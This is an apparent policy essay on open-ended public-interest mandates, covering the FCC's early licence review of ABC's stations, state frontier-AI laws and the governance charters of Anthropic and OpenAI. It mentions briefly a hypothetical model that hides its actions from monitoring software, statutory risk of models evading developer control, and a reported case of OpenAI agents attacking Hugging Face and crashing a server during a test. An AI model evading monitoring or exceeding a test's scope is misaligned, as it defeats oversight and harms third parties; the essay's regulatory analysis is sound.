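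The Supreme Court has never overruled *Red Lion*, but it has not extended the reasoning to newspapers. In *Miami Herald v. Tornillo* (1974), it struck down a law that gave political candidates a right of reply in newspapers, although many cities had only one newspaper. In 1984 it said it would not reconsider the scarcity argument without some signal from Congress or the FCC that technology had made it obsolete. The FCC gave that signal in 1987, when it abandoned the fairness doctrine, but the Court has not taken up the question.

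### The FCC and broadcasters since 2025

In January 2025 the outgoing Democratic FCC chairwoman, Jessica Rosenworcel, rejected four challenges to broadcasters on First Amendment grounds. The Progressive's *Standing Up to Fox News* (2025) reports that three were complaints from a conservative group accusing ABC, CBS and NBC of bias against Donald Trump. The fourth, a petition against renewing the licence of Fox's Philadelphia station, argued that the network had knowingly spread lies about the 2020 election. Preston Padden, a former Fox executive who supported the petition, had asked Democratic politicians for help, but they told him they feared creating a precedent that Trump could use.

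Within days of Carr becoming chairman, the FCC revived the three complaints against the other networks but left the Fox petition dismissed. The Fox petitioners later asked the D.C. Circuit to make the agency review their challenge. The FCC opposed the request, according to Law360's *FCC Denies It's Foot-Dragging Review Of Philly TV License*.

Under Carr, the FCC has also warned daytime and late-night talk shows that they must give political candidates equal time, a rule it had not historically applied to them. It required companies seeking approval for major deals to end their diversity programmes. TV Technology's *FCC Orders Early Review of ABC-Owned Broadcast Station Licenses* lists Verizon, Paramount, Nexstar, Charter and AT&T among those that agreed. A company that needs the FCC's consent to a merger has little reason to challenge in court the agency's authority to make such a demand.

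### The order of 28 April 2026

On 28 April 2026 the FCC ordered ABC's eight stations to apply for licence renewal within thirty days, although their renewals were not due until between 2028 and 2031. In the three-paragraph order, FCC's *In the Matter of The Walt Disney Company* (2026), a division chief in the Media Bureau wrote that the agency was investigating possible violations of the law, including its ban on unlawful discrimination, and that Disney had "purported to respond" to two letters of inquiry. He relied on an FCC rule that allows early renewal when the agency considers it essential to an investigation, but he did not explain why it was essential here.

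He added that early renewal would let the FCC check whether the stations had met their public interest obligations "more broadly", which turned an investigation of employment practices into a review of the stations' whole service. Conservative groups soon petitioned the FCC to deny renewal over the network's alleged bias, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press.

The FCC explained itself more fully in court, in its *Defendants' Combined Motion to Dismiss, Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion for Preliminary Relief* (2026). Carr had told Disney in March 2025 that the FCC was investigating reports that the company used race and gender in decisions about hiring, promotion and pay. Disney answered the second letter of inquiry on 21 April 2026, and the FCC considered the answer deficient. But FCC staff did not send Disney their detailed, eleven-page criticisms until 15 May, more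 than two weeks after the order.

Also that week, on 23 April, Kimmel joked that the First Lady, Melania Trump, had the glow of "an expectant widow". On 27 April the President called for ABC to fire him, and the order came the next day. Disney's answer and Kimmel's joke both came just before the order, so we cannot tell from the timing alone which prompted it. The FCC's choice to call in the licences early is better evidence. In its *Opposition to Petitions to Deny* (2026), ABC told the FCC that, until the day before this order, the agency had not called in any licence early for more than fifty years, and that it had never done so for a group of stations owned by one network.

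### The injunction

ABC, Disney and the stations sued on 18 August, claiming that the FCC was retaliating against them for speech the First Amendment protects. To win, they would have to show that the FCC's action was serious enough to deter a speaker of ordinary firmness, and that the agency would not have taken it without the retaliatory motive. The FCC disputed both points. It argued that Disney, with revenue of $94.4 billion a year, was unlikely to be intimidated, and that the stations could keep broadcasting until the renewal case and any appeals ended.

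On 25 November Judge Loren AliKhan stopped the early renewal proceedings while the lawsuit continues, finding that ABC was likely to prove retaliation. CBS News' *Judge temporarily blocks FCC from reviewing ABC's licenses after network alleged retaliation* reports that her 45-page ruling cited at least eleven times Trump had publicly urged the FCC to take ABC's licences. She wrote that Carr had taken "President Trump's rhetoric as his marching orders". PJ Media's *The Referee Test* (2026), an opinion column, adds that the government admitted it could have held a hearing and sought public comment under its general investigative powers. Its lawyers thought this approach would attract less public input, which is a weak reason to put eight licences at risk.

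The judge called the possible penalty "existential", and ABC had evidence that the threat was already affecting its programmes. According to Laughing Place's *Judge Blocks FCC's Early Review of ABC Station Licenses*, which relays a report by the trade publication Deadline, ABC had put a candidate's interview with Kimmel on YouTube instead of broadcasting it, and had livestreamed a presidential address in July. IBTimes UK's *Former Prosecutor Praises ABC for Choosing To 'Fight Back'* (2026) mentions changes to political guest bookings on *The View*, a daytime talk show. The evidence came from ABC, which had an interest in showing harm, but it counters the FCC's argument that a large company would not be deterred. The stations were allowed to stay on the air, which protected their income but did not remove the threat.

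AliKhan refused a wider order against "any actions, formal or informal" to coerce ABC's editorial choices. Kunzelman and Bedayn (2026), in *Judge blocks FCC from early license review for ABC*, report that she refused because ABC had not specified what those future threats might be. Officials would have struggled to know what such an order prohibited. But the refusal leaves informal pressure largely unrestricted, including remarks like the one Carr made on the podcast in 2025.

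The injunction is not a final judgment. An FCC spokesperson called it "wrong on the facts and wrong on the law", and Carr said three days later that the agency would appeal, as TV Technology reports. He later told CNBC that the case belonged in a court of appeals, according to CinemaBlend's *The FCC Still Has ABC And Jimmy Kimmel In Its Sights*.

The FCC's most serious legal argument is that the district court cannot hear ABC's case. Congress sends challenges to licensing decisions to the D.C. Circuit, and a 1984 precedent stops district courts from hearing cases that might interfere with that court's future review. The FCC says ABC should wait for a final decision, or ask the D.C. Circuit to intervene if the agency takes unreasonably long. But if the FCC kept the case open for two years and then renewed all eight licences, ABC would have no refusal to appeal, even though it would have made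 its programmes under threat the whole time. An appeals court that accepted the FCC's argument could lift the injunction without deciding whether the agency had retaliated.

### Carr's trustee argument and the replies

Carr defends his actions with the public trustee model. In an interview reported by the Hindustan Times, he said that broadcasters had "struck a deal with the American people", which gives them free access to airwaves worth billions of dollars in return for operating in the public interest. In his view, this obligation bars them from distorting the news, broadcasting hoaxes and practising "invidious" discrimination through diversity programmes.

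This version of the argument relies less on scarcity than *Red Lion* did, because the government may attach conditions to a valuable benefit it gives away even if people have many other ways to speak. But although the government charged nothing for the frequencies, many owners paid for them when they bought their stations from earlier licensees. The power to set conditions on a benefit also does not let the government withdraw it to punish criticism. The FCC's brief quotes *Red Lion* to show that nobody has a First Amendment right to a licence, but ABC does not need such a right to argue that the agency may not take away its licences because of its opinions.

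The critics mostly accept that the FCC can enforce the law against discrimination. In its *Opposition to Petitions to Deny ABC Renewal* (2026), TechFreedom argued that the agency should bring an ordinary enforcement action if it had evidence about ABC's employment practices. TechFreedom also argued that if the FCC had a new theory of the public interest, it should propose specific rules that people could challenge in court. Former FCC chairs, commissioners and senior staff, in comments filed by Protect Democracy (2026), called the proceeding a grave violation of the Communications Act and the Constitution.

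The central dispute is whether the FCC would have treated a network the President liked the same way. Carr's campaign against diversity programmes at other companies is evidence that he cares about the issue apart from ABC, but it doesn't explain why this investigation needed eight early renewals, a method the FCC had never used against a network's stations as a group.

### How the safeguards held

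The ban on censorship did not prevent the order, which mentioned no programme. The courts had already limited the ban in Brinkley's case by distinguishing between controlling broadcasts in advance and judging a station's record afterwards. An agency can also avoid the ban by giving another reason for the same penalty, so ABC had to prove that the stated reason was a pretext.

Fixed licence terms gave less protection than they appeared to. To take away a licence mid-term, the FCC must normally begin revocation proceedings, where it has the burden of proof, whereas at renewal the burden usually falls on the applicant. TechFreedom argues that calling a licence in early for renewal lets the agency avoid the revocation safeguards. The FCC replies that Congress allows it to grant terms shorter than eight years, but granting a shorter term is different from cutting short a term the station already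 has. The early renewal power comes from an FCC rule, so Congress could close this gap by barring renewal proceedings before a fixed date.

Bipartisan membership did not help either. By law no party may hold more than a bare majority of the FCC's five seats, but when ABC sued there were only three commissioners: Carr, Olivia Trusty and Anna Gomez, the only Democrat. The staff issued the order without a commission vote. In a statement published by the FCC, Gomez called it the agency's "most egregious" violation of the First Amendment to date, but she had no power to stop it. A drafter who wants minority members to act as a check has to give them the power to block decisions, for instance by requiring a recorded vote, with at least one minority member in favour, before the agency can reopen a licence early.

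Protection from removal has since weakened across the government. In March 2025 Trump fired both Democratic members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), although the statute allowed removal only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. He told them that keeping them was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court upheld the dismissals by six votes to three in *Trump v. Slaughter*. According to National Law Review's *Supreme Court Slaughters Humprey's Executor* (2026), the 1935 precedent survives only for agencies that exercise no executive power.

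FCC commissioners never had written protection from removal, but people had long argued that courts should infer it from the agency's design. That argument is very hard to make after *Slaughter*, since the FCC enforces the law much as the FTC does. Chief Justice Roberts reasoned that such officials use the President's power and so must answer to him. This makes an elected official responsible for what the agency does, but it also lets a President who dislikes a broadcaster's news coverage dismiss commissioners who refuse to act against the broadcaster. Protection from removal would have made little difference in the ABC case, because Carr agreed with the President.

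The courts stopped the proceedings almost seven months after the order and fourteen weeks after ABC sued. By then the network had changed some of its programmes. A small station might not have been able to afford the lawsuit, and a company waiting for merger approval might not have dared to bring it. ABC also had unusually good evidence, because the President had repeatedly called for the penalty in public. Retaliation would have been much harder to prove if he had done so privately.

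## Writing an open-ended mandate for AI developers into law

California, New York and Illinois have laws regulating the developers of the most powerful AI models, but none requires a developer to serve the public interest. California enacted SB 53 in September 2025, Illinois enacted SB 315 in July 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The laws share much of their wording. They define precisely which developers they cover and what those developers must publish, but they set no required level of safety. Each company writes its own safety rules, and the state can penalise it for breaking them.

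### What the current laws leave open

SB 53 covers "frontier models", meaning broadly trained, general-purpose models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train. Its main duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. It is mostly about catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user.

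Under the law, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces, a large developer must write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" on ten topics. For example, it must describe how it decides that a model is capable enough to be dangerous, and which safeguards it then applies. The statute specifies neither the threshold nor the safeguards. The developer must review the framework at least once a year, and can weaken it without official approval as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within thirty days.

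Like the FCC's Blue Book, this approach measures companies against their own promises, which makes it safer to promise little. Suppose one company promises sixty days of outside testing before every release, and another promises outside testing "where appropriate". If both release a model after thirty days of outside testing, only the first has broken the law.

California's Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation, less than 0.2 per cent of a large developer's annual revenue. Amendments to the bill had cut the maximum from $10 million, according to a California Legislature analysis. A fine this small limits officials' power to threaten a company, but it also gives the company little reason to hold back a valuable model. The law looks better if judged as a transparency measure, which is how a California Assembly committee described its "very light-touch" approach. Researchers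 can at least read and compare companies' frameworks, and the law bars a company from making materially false statements about following its own.

New York leaves more to an agency. Gluck (2026), in *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*, notes that the governor's amendments brought New York's act closer to California's but also created an office in the Department of Financial Services. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* lets this office make rules "as needed" to implement the law and consider further reporting requirements if it determines that they would "facilitate safety and transparency". Of the three states, New York comes closest to the FCC's open-ended power, but the office's power covers information, not whether a company may release a model.

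The New York Act also bars large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement, which they must renew at least every two years. The statement mainly lists the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts. Although the requirement resembles a licence, the Act gives the office no power to reject a complete statement on the ground that the model is dangerous. The Secretary of Commerce similarly had no power under the Radio Act of 1912 to refuse a licence to a qualified applicant.

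The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, starting in 2028. The auditor reports on whether the company has "substantially complied" with its duties, including following its own framework, so a company with an undemanding framework could pass easily.

California chose voluntary auditing in SB 813, which the governor signed in September 2026. By 2028 a state agency must publish criteria for designating independent organisations that assess AI risks. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) expressly does not require developers to use these organisations. But developers have some reason to pay for an audit, because one that followed the recognised standards is relevant, though not conclusive, evidence if someone later sues over harm from an AI system.

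The European Union's AI Act sets a more open-ended goal and has much larger penalties. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and mitigate "possible systemic risks" and maintain an "adequate" level of cybersecurity. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American figure. A code of practice makes the duties more specific, partly by having each company write a safety framework and define the risks it will accept. Developers who don't follow the code must show the European Commission that they comply in some other way.

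| Law | Main duty | Who gives it content | Examples of open terms | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Publish and follow a safety framework | The developer | "foreseeable and material", "as appropriate" | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | The same, "in detail" | The developer, with some rules from a state office | "as needed", "reasonable" | $1 million, then $3 million |
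| Illinois SB 315 | The same, with a yearly audit | The developer, checked by an auditor | "substantially complied", "reasonably necessary" | $1 million, then $3 million |
| California SB 813 | None for developers | A state agency, for auditors only | "sufficient technical expertise" | None for developers |
| EU AI Act | Assess and mitigate systemic risks | The developer and the code, under the Commission | "possible", "adequate" | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

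The US federal government has so far relied on voluntary arrangements. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the President created a voluntary pre-release review of frontier models. The White House accord of September 2026 is also voluntary. Vague wording matters less in voluntary agreements because nobody can enforce them, and more precise wording would not make them binding.

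### Numbers that go out of date

A fixed threshold is easy to apply but can become outdated. Suppose that training a model that could help someone make a biological weapon takes 2 × 10²⁶ operations this year, and that better methods halve the requirement each year. Next year a developer could train an equally dangerous model with exactly 10²⁶ operations, and SB 53 would not apply, because it covers only models trained with more than that.

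California's legislature found that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, might one day pose catastrophic risks. From 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the main definitions every year, but the threshold won't change unless the legislature passes another law.

This is the best argument for open terms in AI law, and it is close to the one Congress accepted in 1927. A definition such as "any model capable enough to pose a catastrophic risk" would cover the more efficient model in the example. But SB 53 directs the department to favour definitions that developers can apply early, that are simple and that outsiders can verify. A computing threshold meets the first two criteria fairly well, and outsiders can at least estimate how much computing a company used. A capability definition is much harder to apply early, because a developer could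 not be sure before training whether it would cover the model.

Even when its terms are open-ended, a law keeps up with change only if someone has both the power to revise it and a reason to do so. The FCC could revise its ownership rules under an open-ended standard, yet it defended one of them with outdated reports. A legislature could let an agency move the computing threshold after public comment, but only within a set range, such as 10²⁵ to 10²⁷ operations. The agency could then respond to better training methods without being able to extend the law to every software company.

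### How AI developers differ from broadcasters

Broadcasters owed a duty to the public partly because the government gave them frequencies that other people could no longer use. AI developers, by contrast, buy their own chips and hire their own staff. A state could create a similar exchange by giving developers free computing power in return for public service. SB 53 provides for a consortium to plan a public computing cluster called CalCompute, if the legislature funds it. But the largest developers, which these laws mainly cover, could probably do without it.

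Without such an exchange, a drafter has to justify the duty by the harm a model might do to people who never agreed to the risk. That is a good reason to make developers prevent harm, but a weaker one to make them serve the public, which most companies have no duty to do.

AI developers also have no existing licence that an agency could withhold. A legislature would first have to prohibit unapproved models, a much larger step than adding a condition to a permit system. The FCC can judge a station's record when its licence expires, but a developer may replace a model within months. If the developer publishes the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, anyone can copy them, so nobody can recall them. A decision before release therefore matters more for AI than it did for radio.

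A group of worried users would also have a harder time challenging an AI developer than WLBT's viewers had challenging the station, partly because the developer holds evidence they cannot see. The people who challenged WLBT in Mississippi built much of their case by monitoring a week of its programmes. Outsiders can question a chatbot, but cannot see how its developer tested it or uses it internally. All three states require large developers to report on the risks of internal use, but exempt those reports from public records laws. The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that New York and Illinois expressly rule out private lawsuits over violations, and that only the Attorney General can seek civil penalties in California. California does let employees who report dangers sue if the company retaliates.

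Auditors could fill some of this gap, if there are enough good ones. An earlier version of SB 53 required yearly audits but delayed them until 2030 to give the "nascent industry" of AI auditors time to grow, according to a California Assembly analysis. The final law dropped the audit requirement. Of the three states, only Illinois requires audits, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes, and it gives the industry two years less to prepare than the earlier California bill would have. An Illinois auditor cannot have a financial interest in the developer or charge a fee that depends on what it finds. But the developer still chooses the auditor, which may therefore have an incentive to please the developer so that it is hired again the next year.

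In a 2024 law review article, Neel Guha and colleagues examined whether disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing were feasible for AI. They warned that many proposals are poorly matched to the harms they address, and that goals such as safety, privacy and accuracy can conflict once a regulator has to make them specific. They also doubted that the technical methods and institutions were ready. These doubts are more serious for licensing than for a basic audit, because a licensing agency has to decide whether test results are good enough, while an auditor can just check whether a company ran the tests it promised. Nobody can judge whether results are good enough as reliably as an engineer can measure a radio signal.

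An agency could hire experts or borrow them from the industry. SB 813 partly relies on borrowing, since it requires the agency's working groups to include engineers from competing AI companies as well as safety experts. Competitors may expose each other's self-serving proposals, but they could also agree on criteria that suit them all and exclude newcomers.

The First Amendment status of a model's output is also uncertain. In a preliminary ruling in May 2025, a federal trial judge in Florida let a lawsuit against the chatbot company Character.AI continue, and was not prepared at that stage to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. Even if output is not the developer's own speech, users might claim a right to receive it, much as *Red Lion* recognised the rights of listeners. If output is protected, a regulator could not rely on *Red Lion*'s scarcity argument, because one company's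 model does not stop another from offering its own. A rule against helping users make nerve gas would be much easier to defend than a rule requiring balanced answers about politics.

### Testing a public interest clause

Suppose Congress enacted a one-sentence law, "No frontier model may be deployed unless deployment serves the public interest", and created an agency to apply it.

The clause might fail the intelligible principle test, because almost nothing else in the statute could give "public interest" a meaning. Even if the clause passed, the major questions doctrine might prevent the agency from using it for some purposes. A court could well hold that Congress had not clearly authorised the agency to reject a model because it would put office workers out of a job.

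Suppose a developer applies to release a model that helps chemists find new drugs. The model also makes it somewhat easier to design poisons and could replace 50,000 office workers. One commissioner cares most about the drugs, another about the poisons and another about the jobs. The clause doesn't specify how to weigh these against each other. The commissioners could publish a list of relevant factors, as the FCC did in 1960, but they could use a long enough list to justify either approving or rejecting the model.

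The word "deployed" also causes problems. If it has the same meaning as in SB 53, a company could use a dangerous model internally without approval, because it would not be making the model available to others. It is unclear whether an update counts as a new deployment. If it does, and five developers each make six substantial changes a year, the agency will have only thirty cases a year, but each will need new testing. If a case takes four months, the developer may have made two more substantial changes by then.

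The clause sets no deadline for the agency's decision and prohibits deployment until the agency approves, so the agency could keep a model off the market by doing nothing. A broadcaster, by contrast, stays on the air while it waits for renewal. Courts would be little help to the developer. Judges can overturn a decision that relies on irrelevant factors, but almost any factor is relevant to the public interest, and a developer still waiting for a decision would have no refusal to appeal.

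Companies with approved models would benefit whenever the agency refused or delayed a rival. They could argue that the rival's tests were weaker than theirs, and they would employ many of the people qualified to judge those tests. A large company could also survive a six-month delay more easily than a small one.

The danger to speech would be greater than in broadcasting, because officials would examine a model before the public could use it, whereas the FRC had not examined Brinkley's programmes before they aired. An official who disliked a model's answers about the President could refuse to approve it on safety grounds, and the developer would have to prove the real motive, as ABC had to.

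### A redraft

The worst of these failures are the missing purpose, the power to block a model by delay, and the room to punish it for its opinions. The following version takes its definitions from SB 53 and several of its safeguards from the broadcasting cases:

1. The purpose of this Act is to prevent catastrophic harm, meaning the harms that SB 53 lists. The agency may not refuse a model because of any other harm.
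2. A large developer must notify the agency sixty days before it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model, or starts to use one extensively inside the company. The notice must include results from an independent evaluator. The agency assigns the evaluator and pays it from fees on all large developers.
3. The agency may prohibit the deployment or use only if it finds, on specific evidence, that the model and its safeguards create an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm. If it has not decided within sixty days, the developer may go ahead.
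4. After public comment, the agency must publish tests that a developer can use to show that a risk is reasonable, and review them every year. A developer may offer other evidence instead.
5. The agency may not consider the opinions that a model, its developer or its users express. A prohibition requires a recorded vote with the support of at least one commissioner from outside the President's party.
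6. The agency must publish its reasons, keep a public log of its meetings with developers, and re-examine a random sample of the models it has allowed.
7. A developer may appeal against a prohibition. A group that represents affected members of the public may challenge a decision to allow a model, including one the agency makes by letting the deadline pass.

In the chemistry example, the agency could now consider the poisons but could not refuse the model because of the jobs. It might still count the drugs in the model's favour, since a risk can be reasonable partly because of the accompanying benefits. The redraft does not specify how much weight to give the drugs, so the commissioners would still have to make that difficult judgement.

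Under the narrower purpose, the agency could not act on lost privacy, emotional dependence on chatbots or mass unemployment, however serious they became. Because SB 53 counts the harm from each incident separately, the agency would also have to ignore a model that was likely to kill forty people in each of a hundred incidents, or 4,000 in all. A legislature could fix that by counting related incidents together, but it would have to say which incidents are related. The revenue threshold would also exempt small developers, although California's legislators expected that these developers' models might become dangerous.

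Letting the developer go ahead if the agency hasn't acted within sixty days keeps an idle agency from holding it up, but doesn't protect the public when the agency has too few staff to finish its review in time. If the developer plans to publish the model's weights, it would be safer to require the agency's approval first, since nobody can undo the release.

The ban on considering opinions would make it hard to stop a model that systematically misled voters. The voting requirement could also protect a dangerous model if commissioners from the other party refused to support a justified prohibition. If the President dismissed those commissioners or left their seats empty, the agency could not prohibit anything. A drafter more worried about this than about political misuse could let the agency ask a court for a temporary order while the seats were vacant.

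"Unreasonable" is still an open term, but it is narrower than "public interest" because the agency would have to point to evidence about a particular kind of harm, and a judge or a rival expert could examine that evidence. In practice, the term's meaning would depend heavily on the published tests. At first the agency would probably have to take many of these tests from the developers, so companies that wanted to influence the agency would concentrate on how it wrote them. The public comment period would let outside researchers object before the agency used the tests to decide any case.

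## Writing an open-ended mandate into a company's charter

A company can also take on an open-ended mandate voluntarily, by writing it into the charter it files with the state where it incorporates. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and the business arm of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, are Delaware public benefit corporations whose charters commit them to benefiting humanity. Under Delaware law, the directors decide what that requires, and very few people can challenge them in court.

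### What Delaware law requires

Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations*, the charter must name at least one "specific" public benefit. Almost any good effect on people other than the company's stockholders qualifies, whether artistic, medical, scientific or religious, and so does reducing a harm. Companies have still named benefits as general as the good of humanity.

The directors must then run the company in a way that balances:

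- the stockholders' financial interests;
- the best interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects;
- the benefit named in the charter.

The statute doesn't say how much weight each should get. A director meets the duty to the company and its stockholders if the decision was informed and disinterested, and "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". A decision that most people would consider wrong can pass that last test if at least one sensible person would approve of it. Directors owe no duty under these provisions to the people the benefit is supposed to help.

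Failing to balance the three interests does not in itself count as bad faith or disloyalty unless a director had a conflict of interest or the charter says otherwise. A Delaware company can excuse its directors from paying damages for carelessness, though not for bad faith or disloyalty, so damages for failing to balance the interests are hard to win.

At least every two years, the company must send its stockholders a statement that sets out its objectives, its measures of progress, the relevant facts and an assessment of how well it has done. The board chooses the objectives and the measures. The law does not require the company to publish this statement or have a third party certify its performance, but a charter can.

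Only stockholders can sue to enforce the balance, and those suing must together own at least 2 per cent of the shares. If the company is listed on a national stock exchange, they need only own shares worth $2 million if that is less. Stockholders in ordinary Delaware companies need no minimum holding to sue on the company's behalf, according to a casebook on H2O.

The $2 million alternative greatly lowers the threshold for suing a large listed company. Anthropic listed on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 at $83 a share, which valued it at about $1.1 trillion, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). At that price, 2 per cent of the company would have cost $22 billion, but $2 million would have bought about 24,100 shares, so 241 people with 100 shares each could have sued together. OpenAI is not listed, so its challengers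 would need 2 per cent of its shares, worth about $17 billion at the $852 billion valuation given in SFist's *Federal Jury and Judge Side With OpenAI* (2026).

An advocacy group could therefore gain the right to sue Anthropic by buying enough shares. It would have to buy them in advance, because a stockholder who sues on a company's behalf must generally have owned shares when the board made the disputed decision.

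### A delayed model and a released one

Suppose a company with Anthropic's revenue finishes a new model, and testers find that the model sometimes hides its actions from monitoring software. The board delays the release by three months, which costs the company a tenth of its revenue for the quarter. Based on Anthropic's revenue of $16.96 billion in the third quarter of 2026, that would be about $1.7 billion.

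Stockholders with enough shares could sue over the lost profit. The court would ask whether the directors had studied the test results, whether any of them stood to gain from the delay (by owning part of a rival, for example), and whether a sensible person could have approved it. It would not decide whether three months was the right delay. A board that had seen a worrying test report should win easily.

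Directors of an ordinary company would probably win too, by arguing that an unsafe release would have hurt the business later. The public benefit charter helps most when directors cannot honestly make that argument, because the harm would fall on other people and never cost the company anything.

Now suppose the board ignores its safety staff and releases the model at once, and criminals use it to shut down a hospital's computers. The hospital might sue for negligence, but it could not sue to enforce the charter. Stockholders could, but the release probably made them money, so they would have little reason to sue unless the scandal brought down the share price.

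If they did sue, the court would apply the same test. Directors would have a good defence if they had read the warnings and decided that the model's medical uses justified the risk, but not if they had never asked for the test results, because their decision would then be uninformed. A director whose large bonus depended on the launch date might have a conflict of interest, although under the statute, owning the company's stock does not create one by itself.

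So the law gives directors a strong reason to read a warning and a much weaker one to act on it. Arbitrary-and-capricious review has a similar weakness, but it makes an agency give reasons that a court can test against the evidence, while a board does not have to give the public any reasons.

It is hard to predict how judges would apply the balancing duty to companies this large. Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust* calls the subject "largely uncharted legal territory".

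### Anthropic's trust and its founders

Because the courts are so deferential, it matters a great deal who chooses the directors. In its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before selling shares to the public, Anthropic gives its named benefit as the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI "for the long-term benefit of humanity". It tells investors that it must balance this purpose against their financial interests. As the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) points out, the company also says it cannot assure investors that it will achieve its purpose.

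Anthropic also created a Long-Term Benefit Trust, which gives its five trustees no financial stake in the company. They vote a single special share that gives them a say over a majority of the board. According to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), the company wanted a structure that could commit it to safety while letting it make profits for investors.

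The trust's majority is less secure than it sounds. Head Topics reports that the trust elects three of the seven directors by itself. Other stockholders elect three more, and the seven co-founders control those elections because they hold 50.1 per cent of the votes. The trust nominates the seventh director, but needs the agreement of the board's nominating committee, which the founders are likely to control. The committee's members include Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026). If the trust's three directors wanted to delay a model and the founders' three wanted to release it, the seventh director, whom both sides had accepted, would cast the deciding vote.

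Before the listing, AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* warned that stockholders could apparently overrule or abolish the trust. The founders now have much of that power. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) concludes that they can overrule the trust if the employees join them. Many of the founders and employees own stock and would gain from a profitable release, which is the conflict of interest the trust was meant to avoid. But the founders have pledged to give away 80 per cent of their wealth.

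Founder control makes it difficult for outside investors to force a release. Anthropic warns in its filing that voting shareholders may find it hard to replace directors and managers (Jarvis, 2026, *Anthropic's 'Existential Risks' Warning Sets Stage For AI IPOs*). But the company will still be under financial pressure. It has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, and owes $69.8 billion of that within twelve months. At the end of September it had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments, and the share sale has since added to that. It could afford a short delay to one model, but it might not be able to afford a long halt while those payments came due.

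On the day of the listing, chief executive Dario Amodei promised to take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that the company's systems were safe, according to the Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. The promise is more definite than anything in the named benefit, but it isn't in the charter, and a later chief executive could drop it.

### OpenAI's agreement with two states

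OpenAI began in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit. Its mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can do most work as well as people can) benefits all of humanity. It later built a for-profit business under the nonprofit's control, then proposed a restructuring that would have ended the nonprofit's oversight.

The attorneys general of Delaware and California could intervene because OpenAI was a charity. Delaware's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of the state's nonprofits, and *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (Delaware Department of Justice, 2025) identifies those of OpenAI as "all of humanity". The public benefit corporation statute gives no official the role of representing a company's beneficiaries. Under pressure from both states, OpenAI agreed to turn the business into a public benefit corporation that the nonprofit would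 still control. In October 2025, the attorneys general agreed not to object.

The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) contains most of the terms:

- The nonprofit appoints the business's directors and can remove them.
- On safety and security, the directors may consider only the mission and must disregard stockholders' financial interests.
- A safety committee of the nonprofit's board can halt a release, even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it.
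- The committee's chair may not sit on the business's board. Within a year, the same had to be true of at least one other nonprofit director.
- The business must publish a report on its progress towards the mission at least once a year.
- The nonprofit must give California 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change in the business's mission or control.
- A San Francisco court settles disputes about the agreement.

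On safety questions, this replaces Delaware's three-way balance with a single priority. That improves on the statute but leaves two gaps. Someone must first decide whether a question is about safety, and OpenAI has not said publicly how it draws the line. A training method that saves money but makes a model harder to monitor could count as a safety decision or a business one. The mission is also open-ended, so a director who wants an early release can argue that people will benefit from having the model sooner, without mentioning revenue.

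California has a right to notice but no veto, although its attorney general keeps his existing powers over charities. The nonprofit keeps control only while it holds a special class of stock, which its board can choose to give up.

The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reports that Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, has since provided some evidence against this view. He testified in 2026 that the committee had twice formally asked for models to be delayed, that its requests for more information had held up others, and that the company had not resisted. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of the restructuring, includes his testimony in a review and notes that outsiders have not learned the details of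 these delays.

The committee's record looks weaker for July 2026, when OpenAI's own AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test. According to the same review, OpenAI staff had linked suspicious activity to the test on 27 June but advised that they did not need to stop it. On 4 July the agents crashed an internal server. The company resumed testing three days later, and the attack followed within days. This is close to the example of the board that ignores a warning, but the public record does not show whether the safety committee or any director knew about the earlier problems.

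All the committee's members are part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public sign that it had its own staff. To use its power to halt a release, the committee needs people who can find out early enough that it should. Ten months after the restructuring, Kolter was still the only nonprofit director who did not also sit on the business's board. The campaign has an interest in finding fault, but it had conceded in its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) that the final terms were much better than OpenAI's first proposal.

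### *Musk v. OpenAI*

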